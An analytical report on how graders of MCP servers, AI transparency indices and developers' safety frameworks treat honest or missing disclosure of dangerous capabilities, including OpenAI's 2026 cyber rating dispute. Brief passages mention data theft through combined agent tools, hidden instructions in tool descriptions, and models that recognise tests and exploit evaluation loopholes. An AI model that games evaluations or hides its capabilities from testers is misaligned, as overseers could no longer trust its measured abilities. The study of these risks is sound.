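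A pessimistic default can't stop a maker from attaching a false label, so the specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The schema adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's labels. This keeps untrusted makers from benefiting from false labels, but it also means that an unknown maker can't escape the default by honestly labelling a harmless tool.

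The protocol's maintainers have argued about this from the start. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore untrusted servers' labels. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

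Practice is looser than the specification. According to the same post, many servers have no labels, clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and most clients assume that users trust any server they install. Both client behaviors weaken the incentive to be honest. If a client ignores the defaults, U falls back to zero and a server faces no penalty for leaving labels blank. If a client trusts whatever the user has installed, it accepts a false read-only label.

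Missing labels are still weak evidence of concealment. The protocol's own demonstration server, which shows developers how to use the protocol's features, had labels on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. That month the maintainers accepted a contributor's change, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which labelled all of them. No one had an obvious reason to leave the labels off a demonstration.

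The labels also don't distinguish a tool that can overwrite one note from a tool that can run any command. By April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* counted six proposals for changing the labels, including one from staff at GitHub and OpenAI on the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what is new in the July revision, mentions no change to the labels.

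Even perfect labels would describe each tool in isolation, but users often connect several servers at once, and a grade for a single server misses the risk of combining them. The March post cites Willison's point that data theft becomes easy when an agent has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out. A server that only reads email provides the first two, and a separate server for posting to the web provides the third.

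### How graders use declarations

Several projects, most of them small or very recent, now grade MCP servers. They differ mainly in whether a declaration counts for the maker, against the maker or not at all.

MCPBundles relies most heavily on declarations. Its *MCP Security Methodology* describes an analyser that reads tools' names, descriptions, inputs and labels but never calls a tool, so that it can safely examine a hostile server. By default, the analyser rates missing labels as low severity, along with tools that can destroy things on the user's own machine, and rates tools that can destroy shared infrastructure as medium. A maker who frankly describes a tool that can destroy shared infrastructure therefore gets a medium-severity finding, while one who describes the same tool vaguely and adds no labels may get only a low one.

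The analyser checks whether labels are honest only by comparing them with the maker's other statements. For example, it reports a high-severity finding when a tool is labelled read-only but its description includes a verb like "delete". A maker who also keeps the verb out of the description would pass, so the check catches makers who lie carelessly or who choose the wrong label by mistake.

RiskRubric, the rating system of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, counts transparency towards a single total score. It launched in September 2025 with grades for AI models only. In June, Catteddu (2026) announced in *RiskRubric Updates* that a second version would cover MCP servers and agents, with a new platform due in the third quarter of the year. Security makes up 20 percent of the total, and transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and excessive agency (whether a product stays within its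 intended scope) make up 16 percent each. In the first version, the Alliance checked models' transparency by looking at published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms.

If these parts combine as a simple weighted average, full marks for transparency would offset an 80-point drop in the security score (0.16 × 100 = 0.20 × 80). A very transparent product with poor security could therefore get the same total as one that discloses little but has good security. Catteddu says the weights will be adjusted for each type of product, so the size of this offset may differ for MCP servers.

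However, admitting a capability doesn't necessarily lower a RiskRubric score. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on simulated attacks, considering how often they succeed and how much damage they could do. Hiding a weakness therefore doesn't improve a maker's score if the attacks find it anyway.

CraftedTrust splits 100 points among 12 categories. Permission scope is worth 8 points and measures whether a server requests more power than it appears to need, so a server built to run commands need not lose points for declaring that it does. Declaration accuracy, also worth 8, measures whether the declared tools match the ones the server exposes. Both are sensible things to measure, but 8 points is a small share of the total. A server that scored zero for declaration accuracy and full marks elsewhere would get 92, which is still an A. If its maker had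 also concealed network connections, it could lose up to 10 more points for network behaviour and fall to 82, a B.

Other graders give more credit for what the maker writes. SpiderRating's *How We Score MCP Servers* bases 35 percent of the score on tool descriptions, including whether they disclose side effects and what the tool can access. GitGenAI's *Trust Scorecard methodology* assigns 25 of its 100 points to transparency, including 15 for a link to a code repository and 5 for a logo. A maker can earn those 20 points without disclosing any capabilities. Transparency indices for AI companies have the same problem.

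### Caps after a serious finding

A severity cap stops a good score in one area from making up for a serious problem in another. mcpxray, a free program whose version 1.0 appeared in August 2026, has a simple cap. Scores start at 100 and lose 20 points for each error, 6 for each warning and 1 for each minor note. Any error also caps the score at 60. Errors include leaked passwords, hidden instructions in a tool's description and code that runs shell commands in a dangerous way.

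The cap makes the first error count for more than the second. One error would reduce the score to 80, but the cap lowers it to 60. Two errors also give 60, so the second has no effect. Harmless servers can score below the cap. When mcpxray's developers tested it on one of the protocol's official example servers, the server scored 58 because of seven warnings for things like missing descriptions and loosely specified inputs, while a well-documented server with a leaked password could score 60.

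mcpxray looks for shell commands in the source code, so a maker can't avoid the cap by leaving them out of the description, but can avoid it by withholding the code. Without the source, mcpxray can still start the server and record the list of tools it offers, but the rule about shell commands has nothing to search. The same shell server would score at most 60 with its source available and could score 100 without it. SpiderRating avoids this problem by capping the grade at D for any server with no public source code, as well as at F for critical security problems. The D cap works much like a pessimistic default because it applies when the source is missing.

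A cap also makes a scanner's mistakes matter more. SpiderRating's *We Scanned 5,928 MCP Servers, Then Manually Audited the Worst Ones* reports that automated scanning gave 114 servers an F. When the team checked the worst ones by hand, it found the scanner wrong 14 percent of the time and corrected 16 ratings, which left 98 servers with an F.

Error rates can be much higher. Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran three scanners on 33 servers. Pattern matching produced 27 warnings, of which only 6 were genuine concerns. Nine of the warnings flagged a single browser-control server for things it was built to do, such as taking screenshots and running scripts. MCPBundles reports in *How We Score MCP Server Security* that it dropped an outside set of scanning rules after 10 of the rules' 11 findings proved false. One false finding flagged a weather tool for code execution because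 its description mentioned executing a query.

Scanners that match words in descriptions probably make more of these mistakes when the descriptions are longer. If one match can cap the whole grade, even a maker with nothing to hide has a reason to keep the description short.

### A danger grade beside a transparency level

The MCP Trust Registry rates danger and transparency separately. It publishes a danger grade from A to F, based on a scan, and a transparency level of high, medium or low, based on how many of the labels the maker has filled in. A critical finding caps the danger grade, and the transparency level isn't added to that grade. According to the project's documentation, a low grade with low transparency means "cannot verify safe", which is different from being known to be dangerous.

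The transparency level records whether labels exist, not whether they are true, so a maker who falsely marked every tool read-only would presumably get a high level. CraftedTrust's declaration accuracy category is better here because it compares the declaration with the server.

The registry is more useful as a design than as a source of data. The live site covers 31 servers, and a copy of the catalogue supplied with the software shows 23 grades and withholds eight. The grades haven't changed since 11 July 2026, when the project stopped its weekly scans. An earlier description, MCP Trust Registry's *mcp-trust*, listed 19 servers and one maintainer. By comparison, PointGuard AI, a security company that supplies one of RiskRubric's scanners, has graded 36,527 servers. It is unknown whether any of these grades has changed what makers declare.

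### Four servers under different rules

A made-up example shows how these designs treat makers who declare nothing. Four makers each offer a server. Two of the servers can only read files, and the other two can run any shell command. In each pair, one maker declares what its server can do and the other declares nothing.

Every server starts at 100 points, and a higher score means less danger. The rater deducts 5 points if the most powerful thing a server can do is read files, and 30 if it can run shell commands. The 16 percent weight for transparency comes from RiskRubric and the cap of 60 from mcpxray, but neither project uses the full set of rules. The rows with a scan assume the scan finds everything.

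| Rule | Read-only, declared | Read-only, silent | Shell, declared | Shell, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Deductions for declared powers | 95 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| (b) One total, 16% for transparency | 95.8 | 84 | 74.8 | 84 |
| (c) Cap of 60 for declared shell access | 95 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| (c) Cap of 60 for undeclared shell access found by a scan | 95 | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| (d) Separate danger and transparency scores | 95, high | 100, low | 70, high | 100, low |
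| (e) Separate scores and a pessimistic default | 95, high | 70, low | 70, high | 70, low |
| (e) Separate scores and a scan | 95, high | 95, low | 70, high | 70, low |

Under rule (a), both silent servers score 100 because the rater has nothing to deduct points for. The silent shell server scores 30 points higher than the honest shell server, and higher even than the honest server that can only read files.

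Including transparency in the total narrows the gap between the shell servers to about 9 points but doesn't close it. The rest of the score counts for 84 percent, so the 16 points for transparency can offset a deduction of at most 16 ÷ 0.84, or about 19 points, and the deduction here is 30. A rater could reverse the order by giving transparency more than about 23 percent of the total. But at 50 percent, the honest shell server would score 85 and the silent read-only server 50, so a buyer who used the total to judge danger would choose the wrong one.

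If the rater looks only at declarations, it can't tell the two silent servers apart, because neither maker has declared anything. Any choice of weights that rates the honest shell server above the silent shell server must also rate it above the silent read-only server, which is safer than both shell servers. Someone has to examine the silent servers to distinguish them.

### What triggers the cap

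Rule (c) appears twice in the table because a cap can help or harm depending on what triggers it. If declaring shell access triggers it, the honest shell server drops from 70 to 60 while the silent one stays at 100. The loss from declaring, L, rises from 30 points to 40.

If the cap applies only when a scan finds shell access that the maker didn't declare, the server that declared it keeps its 70 and the one that didn't falls to 60. This adds 10 points to M, the extra penalty for an omission. mcpxray's own cap applies to dangerous code whether or not the maker mentioned it. With the deductions in the example, both shell servers would score 60, so leaving out the disclosure would make no difference to the score.

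Real scans miss things, and a small extra penalty doesn't make up for many misses. If the scan finds the shell access with probability q and the rater otherwise deducts nothing, the silent shell server's average score is

100(1 − q) + 60q = 100 − 40q.

This average equals the honest server's 70 when q is 0.75, so declaring earns a higher score only if the scan succeeds more than 75% of the time. Without the cap, the average would be 100 − 30q, and staying silent would earn a higher score unless the scan never failed. A stricter cap of 40 would lower the break-even point to 0.5, but it would also do more damage whenever the scanner was wrong.

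Such a cap should treat a blank declaration at least as harshly as an incomplete one, or it will favour blank forms, as SkillSpector's deductions do. Letting makers correct a declaration before the cap takes effect would also be fair, since many omissions are careless.

### What a separate transparency score leaves undone

In row (d), the silent shell server still has a danger score of 100. The only difference from row (a) is the "low" transparency score beside it, and whether that helps depends on how people use the two scores. If a company lets its staff install any server with a danger score of at least 80, it blocks the honest shell server and admits the silent one. If it also requires high transparency, it correctly admits only the honest read-only server. But the company is then applying a pessimistic default itself, using information the rater supplied.

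Some buyers won't take that step. In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, many people weren't suspicious enough of missing information, and buyers who see a 100 next to a "low" could make the same mistake. The MCP Trust Registry's warning explains how to read a bad danger grade with low transparency. Buyers probably need more help with a good danger grade and low transparency, because that combination looks like a recommendation.

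Separate scores have an advantage over a single total. Under rule (b), a score of 84 could belong to a harmless server whose maker declared nothing or to a fairly dangerous one whose maker declared everything. Under rule (d), buyers can tell which it is, and the maker can raise the transparency score without making the server look safer than it is.

To lower the silent server's danger score, the rater needs a pessimistic default, a scan or both. The default brings the silent shell server down to 70, level with the honest one, but it does the same to the silent read-only server. If the rater accepts declarations, the read-only server's maker can fix this by declaring it "read-only". But the shell server's maker can then make the same declaration and score 95, well above the honest shell server. MCP's rule about untrusted servers exists to prevent this, but it also keeps the harmless server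 at 70 until somebody checks it.

A scan gives both read-only servers 95 and both shell servers 70, so the danger scores are now correct, and the transparency scores show which servers declared their access. But if the scan finds shell access only 80 percent of the time, the shell server that doesn't declare it averages 76, which is 6 points more than the one that does. Adding the cap for undeclared findings lowers that average to 68.

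The rater can also combine the scan with the default by assuming shell access unless the scan rules it out. The server that doesn't disclose its shell access then scores 70 even if the scan finds nothing, while a read-only server whose code the scanner can fully check scores 95. This is the best of the designs here if the rater distinguishes a scan that found nothing from one that checked all the code. The result would be close to the independent profile that Pandey and colleagues propose for skills.

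When a server runs on its maker's own computers, a scanner can often inspect only the list of tools and their replies. Those aren't enough to rule out much, so the grade will depend mostly on the default. The specification also lets a server's list of tools change over time, so a scan can go out of date. CraftedTrust partly addresses these problems by publishing how deep each scan went, from basic listing information to a manual review. The new version of RiskRubric is due to include a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed to a score. Either would help a buyer decide how much to trust a clean result.

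### Deduction limits and the danger they hide

A severity cap lowers the highest grade a server can get after a serious finding. A deduction limit restricts how many points a server can lose for a declared capability. The two are easy to confuse because both are fixed limits on a score, but they have opposite effects on a maker deciding whether to declare a capability.

Suppose the rater in the example deducts at most 15 points for any declared capability. Under rule (a), the server that declares its shell access rises from 70 to 85, which is still below the 100 for the server that doesn't. Without other changes, only a limit of zero would remove the gap. Combined with rule (b), the 15-point limit reverses the order. The server that declares shell access gets 0.84 × 85 + 16 = 87.4 points, and the other gets 84. If the limit is instead combined with the cap for undeclared shell access, a server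 loses 15 points for declaring it and 40 if a scan finds it undeclared. Declaring then gives the higher expected score if scans detect undeclared access more than 37.5 percent of the time.

The objection is that the cap hides real danger. With the cap, a server that can run any command on a user's computer scores 85, only 10 points below one that can only read files. A company that accepts everything above 80 would install it. CraftedTrust's categories also work as caps. A server can lose only 8 points for permission scope, however excessive its permissions are, so it could in principle score 92 and get an A.

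Defenders of a limit can reply that buyers see more than the grade. If the rater prints "runs shell commands" beside the 85, the buyer knows more about this server than about one with a score of 100 and no disclosures, and anyone who can't accept shell access can rule it out. The rater can also apply the limit only to capabilities the maker has declared, and still deduct the full amount when a scan finds an undeclared one.

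That reply depends on buyers or their software using the list of capabilities, and there is currently little sign that they do. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers reported that no MCP client let users filter tools by their labels or showed the labels in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had switched on. Where software decides based on a single number, the objection is right and the limit is dangerous.

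A rater that publishes two scores has little need for a deduction limit. It can deduct the full 30 points from the danger score, reward openness in the transparency score, and use a scan or a pessimistic default to stop makers who don't disclose from escaping the deduction. A limit makes most sense for a rater that has to publish one total and can't examine the servers itself, and even then it should be no tighter than necessary. In the example with 16 percent for transparency, a limit of 19 points would be just enough.

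## Model cards and capability reports: credit for publishing and low test scores

The companies that build the large models inside AI agents publish declarations much longer than a permission list. Besides model cards, many publish system cards, which also cover the safeguards and tools around a model. For the most capable models, a system card usually includes the dangerous-capability report and the test results behind it. The readers of these documents include businesses that build products on the models, investors, journalists, regulators and the people who rate AI companies.

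Few of these readers can check the results they read. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers and found that 12 published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No developer disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data, and such overlap can raise a model's score. Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, earned no credit for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

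### A point for every answer

The index measures almost only transparency. Wan and colleagues ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model, and each yes earns one point. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Two researchers score each answer independently, and the company can contest the result.

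A company earns the point for risk testing if it tests the model before release and publishes the results at release, whatever they are. IBM published figures for seven kinds of harm, where higher is better. Its lowest was 0.81, for leaking personal information, and it would have earned the same point with 0.30. IBM's total was 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can score well while disclosing bad news. In the notation of the first section, L is zero and B is one point. Wan and colleagues also give a point to some companies that admit they lack a piece of information, provided they name the supplier that has it.

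For the same reason, no company could lose a point by disclosing something, but companies did lose points when they stopped disclosing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither disclosed that information again in 2025.

A high total is still weak evidence that a company has been open about danger. Only five of the 100 questions are in the group on risks, so a company could skip all five and score 95. Every company earned points for publishing its terms of use and a log of changes to its model.

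### Why the average rose and fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in the newest edition, from December 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and gave credit for facts that the companies had not published before. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 questions.

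In this rare case, a rater changed its rules and companies' declarations changed soon afterwards, which suggests that credit for disclosure can lead companies to disclose more. But most of the new information concerned computing power, usage policies and the human labour behind training data, so the case doesn't show that earning a point would persuade a company to publish an alarming test result.

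In 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced more than half the questions and made others stricter. For example, "text generation" no longer counts as a description of what a model can do. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that this was the first edition to change the questions. Only seven companies submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers prepared reports for the other six companies, which scored about half as much on average. Some of that gap is due to missing facts that only the companies could have supplied, and some is probably due to less willingness to disclose.

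The list of companies changed too. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the scores of the nine companies rated in both years fell by only about six points on average. Stricter questions may also explain some of that drop. Some disclosure did decline, however. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4.

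### Capabilities in public, risks in private

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. The index gives one point for each practice, so its scoring can't explain why fewer companies did the second.

Wan and colleagues suggest an explanation from outside the index. Capability results help sell a model, while risk results could increase a company's liability and lead customers to sue. The gap between reporting of capability and risk results is large, and it resembles the comparison between harmless and costly omissions in the first section. But risk tests are also harder to design and run than standard capability tests, so fear of bad news may not explain the whole gap.

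### Grading the promises

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, grades a different kind of document, the safety frameworks in which many leading developers have published their capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 51 percent.

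SaferAI's criteria penalise vagueness. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also object to phrases like "may consider" in passages about pausing development. The criteria don't penalise a company for admitting that a model is dangerous, because they assess written commitments, not test results for a particular model. A company may behave better or worse than it promises in its framework.

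A precise promise can improve a company's rating but also expose it to fines. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators could enforce a promise to pause at a stated test score much more easily than a promise to consider pausing, so a few more percentage points from SaferAI may not be worth the legal risk.

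### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines companies' promises, practices and known harms in its grades. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the newest edition in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators, which each expert could weight as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

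Companies got lower grades for being vague or silent. The experts criticised frameworks without quantitative thresholds, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which offered little to assess, all got an F for risk assessment. Known harms also lowered grades, including lawsuits over users' suicides and a $375 million jury finding against Meta. A company can't hide these by leaving them out of a system card. By contrast, the experts praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave.

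OpenAI came closest to being penalised for candour. It was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to its own staff's use of a model, and said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute then advised OpenAI, and none of the others, to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI still ranked first for risk assessment. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the admission lowered OpenAI's grade.

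The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development, a criticism that a company with no such pledge could not face. But these four still received the highest grades for safety frameworks, so the index favours companies that weakened their promises over companies that made none.

| Rating | What it grades | Vague statement | No statement | Dangerous test result |
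|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Whether information is public | Usually no point | No point | Same point as a reassuring result |
| Stelling and colleagues | Written safety commitments | Low score | Lowest score | Not considered |
| Future of Life Institute | Promises, practices and known harms | Lower grade | Often an F | Left to the experts |

None of the three has a rule that deducts points when a developer reports a dangerous capability. All three have trouble with a report that is accurate but incomplete. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful.

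### A truthful score that is too low

A developer can report every test result accurately and still understate what its model can do. The model may have failed for reasons a determined user could fix, such as lacking a necessary tool, stopping early or putting its answer in the wrong format.

The number of attempts allowed can affect a test score as much as the model does. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

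A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If a model succeeds in 15 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.85^k.

With eight attempts, this comes to about 0.73. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will tend to misunderstand it again. The right number of attempts to count depends on the danger. Someone who can run a model overnight and recognise a good answer benefits from all eight, but an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm may get only one.

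In 2024, researchers at Google raised a model's score on one of Meta's cyber tests from 5 percent to 100 percent by finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its Claude models on a set of AI research tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, so differences in the test set-up may explain part of the gap.

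Weak elicitation lets a developer under-declare a model's capabilities without making a false statement, so a penalty for lying doesn't apply. Outsiders are unlikely to discover it unless they can test the same model with better methods. A transparency index gives the developer the same point whether its elicitation was weak or strong. The index could give more credit for tests that outsiders can repeat, but in 2025 IBM was the only company that published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

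A report can also include scores that readers can't interpret. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests related to biological and similar weapons and concluded that the model was not dangerous in this respect. It gave no human scores for comparison and didn't explain what results would have led it to a different conclusion.

### What companies report about elicitation in 2026

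Reporting has improved among the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented structured elicitation. They tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which don't refuse dangerous requests, and used scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The institute called Anthropic's elicitation strong in tests of autonomous research and scheming. It found Google DeepMind's model cards somewhat less detailed than the other two companies' reports, and xAI's elicitation weak.

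This is progress, but the institute's elicitation indicator measures how openly companies describe their methods. A clear description helps an expert spot an obvious weakness, such as giving the model only one attempt or leaving out a tool, but it does not show how much better the model could have done. Almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed. No company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute graded. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help.

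Good testing is also becoming harder. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A developer could therefore use good tools, allow many attempts and still publish a score that is too low.

### Results before and after safeguards

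A model may also score low only because it refused to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, propose in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies report two sets of results. The first would measure what a model can do before the company adds safeguards. The second would measure whether the safeguards stop it from helping with dangerous requests, including when someone tries to bypass them.

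Few companies at the time reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported results from versions of Claude that rarely refused requests, but none with the safeguards in place. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered little more than a statement that it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its R1 model.

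Bowen and colleagues tested four models to show why both results matter. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they used questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
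|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both columns to compare the models' risks. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have similar scores in the last column, but o1 knew considerably more, so a stolen copy of it, or a new way around its refusals, would be more dangerous. The difference between o1 and GPT-4o appears only in the last column. Bowen and colleagues applied cut-offs of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They stress that these numbers are arbitrary and that the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation.

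Reporting capability and safeguard results together could reduce the penalty for candour. A company that admits to a high capability can show in the same document that its safeguards work, and a rater can judge the two separately. This helps less with models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove many of the safeguards, so the capability result matters most. It also doesn't fix weak elicitation. If testers fail to bring out the model's knowledge, the capability result will be too low, and if they don't try hard to get around the safeguards, the safeguard result will look too reassuring.

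Bowen and colleagues would therefore also give government AI security institutes access to models without safeguards, under strict security. They ask companies to disclose at least whether a model has crossed a preset threshold, and suggest publishing the raw scores too. The leading companies now document helpful-only tests, which provide the first half of what Bowen and colleagues asked for.

### Incentives, cost and difficulty

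Developers have reasons to prefer low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, because a high score can oblige them to add safeguards, delay a release or explain themselves to a government. But nearly every mistake in elicitation also lowers the score. A missing tool or a short time limit hides ability whether the tester was careless, short of money or hoping for a low result. Elicitation is difficult, and honest testers who do it badly would also be expected to produce a series of underestimates.

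Cost explains some gaps better than others. Human uplift trials need many participants and a lot of time, and they might also produce alarming results, so we would expect companies to avoid them under either explanation. Extra attempts at an automated test are much easier to arrange. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic counted only one attempt on AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. Ten attempts take roughly ten times the computing power, but that is probably a small expense compared with training the model, so cost alone seems a poor reason for stopping at one.

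A lack of resources also can't explain most of the missing disclosure in the transparency index. Writer, a start-up, scored 72, while Google scored 41 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues think companies like Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, have more reason to be open because their customers ask for more documentation. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data.

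Some companies gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 questions. Google mentioned trade secrets and the risk that others could reverse-engineer its models. Companies may not volunteer every motive, but these answers are better evidence of motive than a count of omissions, and they suggest that companies withhold information more out of concern about competitors than about ratings.

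The evidence on the low test scores themselves is less clear. The three indices are unlikely to have caused them, since none deducts points for a high score. A developer's own thresholds could have, and comparing how one company runs different tests would help show whether they did. If the company allowed many attempts and good tools on the tests it advertises but not on tests of dangerous capabilities of similar difficulty, incentives would be the more likely explanation. Google DeepMind's revision is some evidence against deliberate concealment in that case, because the company itself replaced 0.15 with 0.72.

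## OpenAI's cyber ratings: the cost of declaring High and Critical

A developer's own thresholds can give it a reason to prefer low test results. OpenAI nevertheless raised its cybersecurity rating twice in 2026, and the higher ratings brought delays, extra work and an accusation of breaking the law. OpenAI rates its own models. It wrote the rating scale, runs most of the tests and decides the result. It loses no points by declaring a dangerous capability. In the notation of the first section, L consists mainly of the duties OpenAI has promised to take on at each level.

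OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in the improvement of AI itself. It covers risks of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An earlier version had two lower levels, which OpenAI dropped because it had not used them in its decisions.

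### The two thresholds

The cybersecurity definitions use two technical terms. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| The model can | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from only a general goal |
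| Duties before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Duties during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard |

To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests with score thresholds set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, weighs the scores with any other evidence. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. A score above a threshold therefore doesn't commit the company to a High rating, and no outsider can impose one.

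### High without proof

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but chose the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the preset levels on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which cover hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on company networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. The model also solved none of the multi-stage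 attack scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, a security company.

OpenAI could therefore have defended a lower rating. It had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model's performance wasn't consistent enough. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the older model scored 87 percent and the new one 90 percent. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The larger gap on the network scenarios was a better reason to change the rating, but a company that wanted a lower rating could have cited the web application result.

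The rating had immediate drawbacks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, the interface that lets customers' own software use a model at scale. People who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identities to keep the most advanced functions. OpenAI also ran a monitoring system tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this led to false alarms. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 24 percent of the answers it flagged were actually high-risk or harmful.

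### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days the rating also led to a legal accusation. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating requires, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Examples of misalignment include a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law by violating its framework.

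OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called its wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have changed its plan before the release.

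The text favours the critics, though not decisively. A careful reader could reach OpenAI's interpretation, but few would reach it first. OpenAI's list of duties for High requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. However, elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which gives its interpretation some support.

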